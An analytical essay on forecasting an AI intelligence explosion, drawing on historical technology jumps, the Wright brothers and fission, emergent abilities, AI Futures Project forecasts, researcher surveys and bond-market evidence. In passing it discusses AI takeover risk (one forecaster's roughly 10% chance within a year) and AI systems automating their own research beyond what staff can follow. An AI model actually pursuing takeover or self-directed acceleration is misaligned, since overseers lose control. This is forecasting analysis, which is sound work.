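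Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the conditions comes about. If governments pause, nobody learns whether the risk without a pause was 40%, so a forecaster who wanted a pause could have published 95% without being found out. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules don't generally reward correct reports even for conditional forecasts. One of their solutions ties part of the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for whoever acts on the forecast. This would be difficult to apply to an event that might leave nobody able to pay the reward.

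Even under the condition that does come about, the outcome would reveal little. If governments paused and no takeoff followed, the forecaster could say the pause had worked, and a sceptic could say there had never been any danger. By her own figures, a year without a takeoff had a 60% chance even if nobody paused.

Some Covid forecasters avoided the problem by predicting only a short time ahead, before new health measures could affect the numbers. This would also work for a takeoff. If governments need months to arrange a pause, a forecast for next week can't change next week's risk, so an ordinary probability can be correct. But this works only because the forecast comes too late for governments to act on it.

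## How often past advances came without warning

A takeoff forecast is a claim about discoveries that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict such discoveries scientifically. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, quotes the central step of his argument from the book's 1957 preface: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Since new knowledge strongly affects history, Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either.

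The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells Popper's example of a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent it because he just has. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer in 2015, two years earlier than they did. Anyone who had predicted it in full detail then would likewise have invented it.

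Popper's argument is narrower than it seems. MacIntyre applies it only to radically new concepts, and thinks people could predict flying machines because they already knew about birds and machines. Popper himself allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The concept of an intelligence explosion is old, since Good described it in 1965. Nobody can describe in advance the algorithms that would drive one, but a forecaster can still say that somebody will probably find them, just as a doctor can expect a better cancer drug within ten years without knowing its formula.

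Similarly, Yudkowsky has long argued that people can predict where a smarter agent will end up better than they can predict its moves. Vinge ran into the difficulty of predicting the moves when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves at every turn, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. You are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue.

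Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point to AI systems that build their own successors. An AI could have good reason to think its successor would be better at research without knowing what the successor would discover. But this kind of confidence depends on already knowing how capable the system is, so it doesn't help predict when such a system will arrive. To predict that, people usually look at how earlier technologies arrived.

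### Jumps in 38 technological trends

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The group collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused such jumps, then found historical data on 38 related trends, such as the height of the tallest building. It extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and measured how many years early each new record came. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

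AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible extension of it would have reached the new point. Ten events passed both tests:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, late 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
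| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
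| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even in these trends, such jumps made up only 14% of total progress on average.

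Jumps in progress were most common in things that people weren't mainly trying to improve. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that measures of a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, including smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for other measures. The Paris Gun, for instance, sent shells 25 miles up because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from far away and was willing to sacrifice accuracy and destructive power. This fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother when people work directly on the thing that improves, as AI companies do. But Grace left open whether effort itself makes a trend smoother.

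Some jumps happened because a technology had to cross a threshold before its progress mattered. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles had a similar threshold, since one that coasts most of the way across an ocean has to travel very fast. Grace thinks someone who watched rockets improve faster than planes could have forecast the 1957 jump. Full automation of AI research may be another such threshold. If AI still needs people for years because it lacks one skill, it could be far better than them at everything else by the time it acquires that skill.

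The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date and also appears in growth models of an intelligence explosion. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, but extending the curve gives infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Instead, by many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for forty years. The accelerating trend had run into a limit that wasn't visible in the data, though one case can't show what AI would do.

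AI Impacts measured how abrupt progress was, not whether people saw it coming. Engineers had tried and failed several times to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, so the jump in message speed can't have completely surprised anyone who followed their efforts. To find out how much warning people had, we need to know what they expected at the time.

### Powered flight and nuclear fission

Two cases often come up in arguments about AI, largely because of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that important technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the scientists who are about to build them.

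His first example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903. Wright himself reported the remark in a speech to the Aéro Club de France in November 1908, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces. He said the mistake had shocked him so much that he had avoided predictions ever since.

Wilbur Wright recalled his 1901 prediction seven years later, in a self-deprecating remark while accepting a medal, so we can't tell how seriously he meant it at the time. In a letter from May 1900, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he wrote that he had for some years been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". He also kept building aircraft after 1901, which would have been odd if he was sure they wouldn't fly in his lifetime.

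People further from the work made worse predictions. In 1903 a *New York Times* editorial said a flying machine would take one million to ten million years to develop, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. Most people also took years to learn that the Wrights had flown. By October 1905 the brothers could stay up for half an hour and turn in circles, but American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* describes them as still unknown to the press and public. They didn't fly publicly until 1908.

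The usual example for nuclear energy is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in 1933 called talk of using it "moonshine". His full sentence, quoted in Badash, Hodes and Tiddens's *Nuclear Fission* (1986), applied only to using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Taken literally, Rutherford was right, because nobody knew about fission yet. But he was also irritated by what he saw as wild speculation, and several other physicists, including Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein, shared his doubts, as Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* notes.

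Leo Szilard's story is better evidence that timing is hard to predict. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and spent years looking for an element that could sustain one. Nobody had thought about the question for longer, but his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, describe how he gave up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium at almost the same time. Szilard heard about it in January and cancelled the withdrawal on the 26th, 36 days after his letter.

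Yudkowsky's example is Enrico Fermi, who he says was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he built the first reactor. According to Szilard, Fermi had called it a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he answered "10 per cent". That matches Yudkowsky's 90%, but "impossible" is too strong. Fermi had already raised the idea at a meeting in Washington, and he soon set up an experiment to test it. He was also arguing with Szilard about secrecy, and thought it was cautious to play the possibility down. The reactor's success doesn't prove that 10% was a bad forecast. Yudkowsky adds that in 1940 Fermi spoke of a chain reaction as fifty years away, but admits that he no longer has a source for this.

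The public had heard about atomic energy for decades before fission was discovered. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel before the First World War. Yet Badash and colleagues found that the discovery shocked physicists. Even in 1939, many of them thought a weapon was so far off that the next generation would have to build it.

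Still, attentive readers of physics research had more than six years of warning before Hiroshima. In March 1939, Szilard and a colleague took one afternoon to detect the neutrons that a chain reaction requires, and a French team published the same finding in *Nature* that month. The bomb was one of the largest jumps AI Impacts found, but wartime secrecy caused much of the public's surprise.

### Whether there can be a fire alarm

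Yudkowsky concludes from these cases that outsiders say a technology is far off because they can't see how to build it, and that they will keep thinking so until somebody else has worked it out. His second conclusion is about how people respond to danger. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else knows about the danger, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He says AI will never have one, because every sign of danger will be open to argument.

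The historical cases only partly support the first conclusion. Yudkowsky chose two inventions whose experts were too pessimistic, but experts have also been too optimistic, as Good was in expecting an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. A fair test would compare every dated forecast with what happened, for a list of technologies chosen without knowing what the experts had said. The cases do show that "I can't see how to do it" is weak evidence that something is decades away.

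Eliezer Yudkowsky tested how much experts know by questioning a panel of famous AI researchers at a conference, most of whom had agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. The panel was much less comfortable talking about two years than about decades, and only two members answered, after a silence. One said that a robot wouldn't be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that AI wouldn't score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%. Within months it had reached about 70%, still too low to prove the forecast wrong.

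The second conclusion has held up less well. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made many people take AI seriously at once, and politicians could discuss AI risk without looking foolish. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* says that Yudkowsky's essay therefore seems to have been wrong in at least one key respect. Yudkowsky was still right that people would argue over what the release meant, as they do over every later sign, and it didn't show anyone how much time was left.

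Yudkowsky concedes that people can sometimes make confident predictions about timing one or two years ahead, and that Fermi was no longer in doubt three months before the reactor started, because by then he was running the project. If takeoff resembled these cases, the leading company's staff would know first and might have months of notice. But once the work was fully automated, the AI systems would be closest to it, and the staff might have as little warning as the physicists who weren't in Chicago.

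### Sudden abilities in language models

Progress in older AI records was fairly smooth. AI Impacts found no jump in chess programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018 that equaled even ten years of progress at the previous rate. It also found no such jump in image recognition in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom, won a major contest, though the image-recognition trend was only two years long.

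Some abilities of large language models seemed to appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did well. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the small models. If so, a company might train a slightly larger model and find that it could do something dangerous.

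Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in the models' abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% a digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. They found that many jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit.

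Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. But in 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems from much smaller models, some of which used a thousandth of the computing power. So some abilities can be predicted if someone chooses the right measure in advance.

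The reply is also less reassuring than its title suggests. In a lot of real work, as in the ten-digit sum, one mistake ruins the result. Suppose an AI research project has ten steps that must all succeed. If an AI's reliability on each step rises from 80% to 95%, the share of projects it finishes rises from about 11% to about 60%. Someone who tracked only finished projects would be surprised, even though progress on the individual steps had been ordinary.

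### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is a recent test case for forecasting such progress. In Patel's account, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2026 they were solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones nobody had seriously tried. Later that year OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

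Yudkowsky and Christiano had estimated the chance of one of these steps in advance. In their Olympiad bet in early 2022, Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI's success therefore carried at least 3.6 bits of surprise for Christiano and at most 2.6 for Yudkowsky. Both had thought about AI progress for years, and Christiano, who expected gradual change, was further off. One event is not enough to show which of them is the better forecaster.

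Patel interviews the heads of AI companies for a living, but what came next still surprised him. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, after changing his mind over about three months, he expected it by 2030. The mathematics results were a large part of the reason, which suggests that he hadn't expected them so soon.

By the end of 2025, forecasters had three years of steep progress on which to base a sensible probability. The direction was easy to see, but it was hard to judge how far progress would go in the next twelve months. MacIntyre would have said that nobody could have forecast it better. He argued that no program could predict which open questions mathematicians will settle within ten years, because Alonzo Church had proved that no procedure can decide in general whether a mathematical statement has a proof.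 But Church's result doesn't prevent a forecaster from giving a sensible probability, because it only rules out a method that always gives the right answer.

Patel quotes Ord's view that there is still very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". So a forecaster might have been right to doubt that AI would soon be a great mathematician and still have failed to predict the Millennium Prize result, because that result turned out not to require a great mathematician.

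### What base rate history gives

AI Impacts' figures give a rough base rate, but it depends heavily on whether one counts by year or by data point. Its trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which would mean about a 1% chance in a decade. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If AI companies set five new records a year, the chance of at least one jump among a decade's fifty records is about 51%. Both rates are probably too high for a typical technology because of how AI Impacts chose its trends. The yearly rate includes centuries in which very little happened, while the per-record rate treats records a few months apart like records that were often decades apart. The true chance for AI is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

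AI is already improving so fast that a few years' progress is enough to change the world, so a hard takeoff needn't count as a large jump by AI Impacts' standard, which includes only jumps of ten or more years of progress. If software efficiency doubles every 141 days, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a thousandfold gain represents just under four years of ordinary progress. Making that gain in four weeks would be extraordinary, but it would still fall below the ten-year threshold. Davidson and Houlden think software may have only 6 to 16 years of progress left before it reaches its limits, so a hundred-year jump on a fixed stock of chips might not be possible.

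The greater difficulty is that none of the 38 technologies did its own research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains Popper's distinction between a scientific law, which holds everywhere, and a trend, which may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Every trend that AI Impacts studied depended on people doing the research, and full automation would remove that condition. The base rate is therefore more relevant to the takeoff that Byrnes expects, in which somebody discovers a new learning algorithm, than to one in which AI systems speed up their own development.

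## What forecasters, researchers and markets have predicted, and how they did

No earlier technology did its own research, so AI forecasters' track record may be a better guide than the history of inventions. The AI Futures Project has the most useful record because it publishes dates and probabilities, grades its forecasts publicly and explains why it changes them. Since April 2025, it has moved its dates later, then earlier, then earlier again after a single report.

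### The dates behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* depicts a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, thought 2027 was the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had already slipped to 2028, meaning he saw an even chance of one by then. His co-authors had later medians, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Many readers nevertheless assumed that the writers expected the takeoff in 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they chose a detailed story, though a vague one is more likely to come true, because it gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

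The year a forecaster considers most likely can easily come before their median. Suppose the chance of an event is 15% before 2027, 20% in 2027, and 65% spread thinly over the following decades. The most likely single year is 2027, but the event will probably come later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the team's old most likely year with a new median when the team published new dates, which made the change look bigger than it was.

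Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Both medians had previously moved much further in the other direction. Kokotajlo's fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old model, and with Lifland's inputs the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later. New evidence explains only a small part of that delay. Roughly one year came from new estimates of the inputs, one from slower growth in chips and staff, and one from counting the chips that experiments need. The other two came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model did not account for ideas getting harder to find, and it contained a bug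 that exaggerated AI's early help.

### How they graded themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality was on schedule and 0.5 that it was moving half as fast as predicted. Overall, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

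The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue hit about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall figure to 75%.

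The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's speed-up of software research, which matters most for a takeoff, was only 17% of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that the speed-up had started from a lower level than the scenario assumed, because they had since decided that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they thought when they wrote it.

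By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario. Some of the scenario's predictions were clearly wrong. China had not merged its AI projects, and a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI had hardly changed.

### An acceleration with a chance of under 4%

The forecast dates had begun to move earlier again in April. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

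In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used a simpler method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that this gain was doubling every five months. He thought AI could replace all the coders once it made them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to May 2028. Two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of coding tasks, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

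His final median for the arrival of automated coding was November 2027, with an 80% chance that it would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070.

METR published its assessment of Anthropic less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

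All of the forecasters then moved their forecasts for full automation of AI research to 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They supported the new date with several calculations. A straight-line projection of AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, and an exponential trend in the labour uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Three methods had also agreed in August, and the new results are less independent than they look, since nearly all rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. The last result also comes from a small and unusual set of runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction.

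### Why the early signs surprised people who expected them

Kokotajlo and his colleagues had spent years saying that AI would speed up AI research, but they were still surprised by how soon it seemed to do so. This was partly because in December they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would help early on. They had good reasons for the change, but it made their forecast less accurate. METR's figure was about five months ahead of their original scenario, and further ahead of the corrected one. The error they fixed may have been cancelling out another one.

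In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he still intuitively expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later, but that his intuition was probably wrong and he would mostly go with the model. This case shows how much a forecast can depend on whether the forecaster trusts intuition or a model at the time, though a single case doesn't show that intuition is more accurate.

The forecasters also lacked evidence available to people inside the companies. Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many of the November revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their own acceleration. That seems a little harsh, because companies have reasons to exaggerate and an outside check deserves more weight than an announcement.

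The estimate, or AI's share of it, could also be too high. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7, and thinks METR would report that speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. The report should raise her probability to only 18%. The forecasters raised theirs much further, which makes sense if they already doubted their model and so didn't fully believe the 4%.

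Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings, thought they had moved too far. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the report is evidence only about automating AI research. People with later dates often expect the delay to come after that, when AI needs data from other fields, and METR didn't study that step. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position in between. He thinks the report is strong evidence that full automation is closer and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow, because a larger speed-up suggests a stronger feedback loop.

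The reversals alone are not a bad sign, because under Carlsmith's rule a long run of changes in one direction, like Kokotajlo's from 2018 to 2022, would look more suspicious. But a reader who planned around the January 2026 medians would have had to redo those plans by November.

### Where individual forecasters stand

Other forecasters have given numbers too, but for different events.

Paul Christiano, who argued against Yudkowsky that progress would be gradual, now sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He gave this estimate in an interview shortly after joining OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of AI taking over within a year at nearer 10% than 1%. These estimates are consistent with his older view, since gradual progress can still lead to superintelligence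 soon.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that there will be a software intelligence explosion, which he describes as something like ten years of progress in six months on a fixed stock of chips. In a debate with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even the lower estimate is high enough that governments need a plan.

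Earlier in 2026, before METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast in *Automating AI Research* when a leading model would be able to train its own successor without human help. He thinks most AI research is patient engineering that AI can already do, but he kept his probability for 2027 lower because AI had shown little sign of radical new ideas. If no model can train its successor this way by the end of 2028, he says, current methods probably have some fundamental flaw.

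| Forecaster | Event | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if development doesn't slow | Within a year of November 2026 | About 1 in 3 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Mowshowitz | Full automation of AI research | In 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Clark | A leading model trains its own successor | In 2027 | 30% |
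| Clark | A leading model trains its own successor | By the end of 2028 | About 60% |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expects it, no number given |

These forecasts are all about when AI will reach a certain level, not about a takeoff in days or weeks. Most would be correct whether the last stretch took three weeks or eleven months. Clark expects whatever follows full automation to be nearly impossible to forecast.

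The AI Futures Project has come closest to addressing a takeoff in weeks. In August it began to simulate the training runs needed to turn better algorithms into better models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. In a quarter of his simulations, Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, also set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts, to allow for delays the model might have missed.

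### Interviews with 25 researchers

People who publish forecasts may not be typical of people who build AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on 40-to-60-minute interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

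The interviewers asked how AI would change AI research, whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion, and which milestones would show that one was near. They also asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research, how worried people were, and whether governments should set limits that trigger a response when crossed.

Most participants described AI first helping with coding, then taking over parts of research, and finally running whole projects. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and 11 mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Many thought that having good ideas, or telling good ideas from bad ones, would be harder to automate than carrying ideas out.

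Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the difference, some company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. So the company researchers probably have both better information and stronger reasons to be biased.

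There were exceptions. One company researcher rejected the picture of somebody suddenly getting self-improvement to work, and expected a much more gradual process.

Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about release, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep them private, outside forecasters will have less evidence just when a takeoff becomes possible.

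The proportions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% took part. They found some of the invitees by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts. They also didn't ask how long a takeoff would last.

### Larger surveys

AI Impacts surveyed far more people in 2023, getting answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116. The second event should follow fairly closely from the first, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through. Respondents also gave different answers when asked for the probability of an event by a given year instead of the year in which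 it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project cites this as a reason not to defer to experts.

An earlier AI Impacts survey, in 2016, asked more directly about speed. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level. The survey didn't ask about the chance of this happening within weeks, which must be lower.

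The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts since 2025. In the first results, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The scenario describes only what AI can do by 2030, and AI could reach that level through five years of steady progress, so the 23% isn't the probability of a hard takeoff.

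### Interest rates

Experts can give careless answers to a survey at no cost. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behaviour is a separate kind of evidence. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, that prices already reflect what investors know.)

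The argument works whether AI turns out well or badly. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more to attract savings. If people expect to be dead in ten years, they have even less reason to save. A simple version of the standard formula is

real interest rate ≈ ρ + θ·g + h

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. h is the yearly hazard rate of an event that would make savings useless, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has plenty.

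If investors saw a 30% chance of such an event within ten years, or about 3.5% a year, the yearly interest on a ten-year bond would rise by about 3.6 percentage points. If they agreed with Kokotajlo that there is an even chance before 2029, the rate on a two-year bond would rise by about 40 percentage points. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, long-term inflation-protected US government bonds paid less than 2%. They concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

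In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if each release had made investors expect a takeoff sooner. In a standard economic model, the fall means that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

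Their result is hard to interpret. Investors know roughly when big releases are coming, so a good model can still lower yields if they had hoped for a better one. There were few releases, and over several weeks yields also respond to inflation figures and central banks. Neither study covers the AI results of 2026.

A more basic objection is that expecting a takeoff could make some people save more, which would push interest rates down. Someone who thinks AI will take her job and enrich only shareholders has a strong reason to build up savings first. Uncertainty about the future can also make people save more.

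Informed investors may also be unable to correct bond prices. A trader who thinks interest rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds, but she profits only if other investors come to agree while money is still useful. They would have time to change their minds during a takeoff that lasted several years, but a three-week takeoff without earlier signs might be over before bond prices moved much. Low rates are therefore better evidence against a widely expected, gradual transformation than against a hard takeoff, and they provide almost no evidence about how long a takeoff would last.

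Predictions on forecasting websites are very different. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combination of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that gave general human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. People on those sites mostly compete for points or play money, but they have at least thought about the question, which bond traders may not have done.

### Scoring forecasters before the event

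A hard takeoff can happen only once, so whether it happens is weak evidence of who forecasts well. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 20% chance by a certain date and another gives it 60%. If it happens by then, the evidence favours the second forecaster by three to one, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the first by two to one. Either forecaster could easily look better by luck, and if the takeoff happens, it will be too late to use what we learn about them.

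Precursors are more useful because there are many of them. If the same two forecasters disagreed as sharply about ten independent precursors, and six of the ten happened, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by about 46 to 1. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. Its author wishes the company had also predicted intermediate steps.

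Some predictions about precursors to a takeoff can already be scored. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach gold by then, so Yudkowsky's estimate of over 16% was better than both. In 2025, one company researcher told Field and colleagues that he would plan on the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every four months. AI systems could then manage tasks of one or two hours, so at that rate they would have reached three to six hours by February 2026. Clark puts Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month, at about twelve hours.

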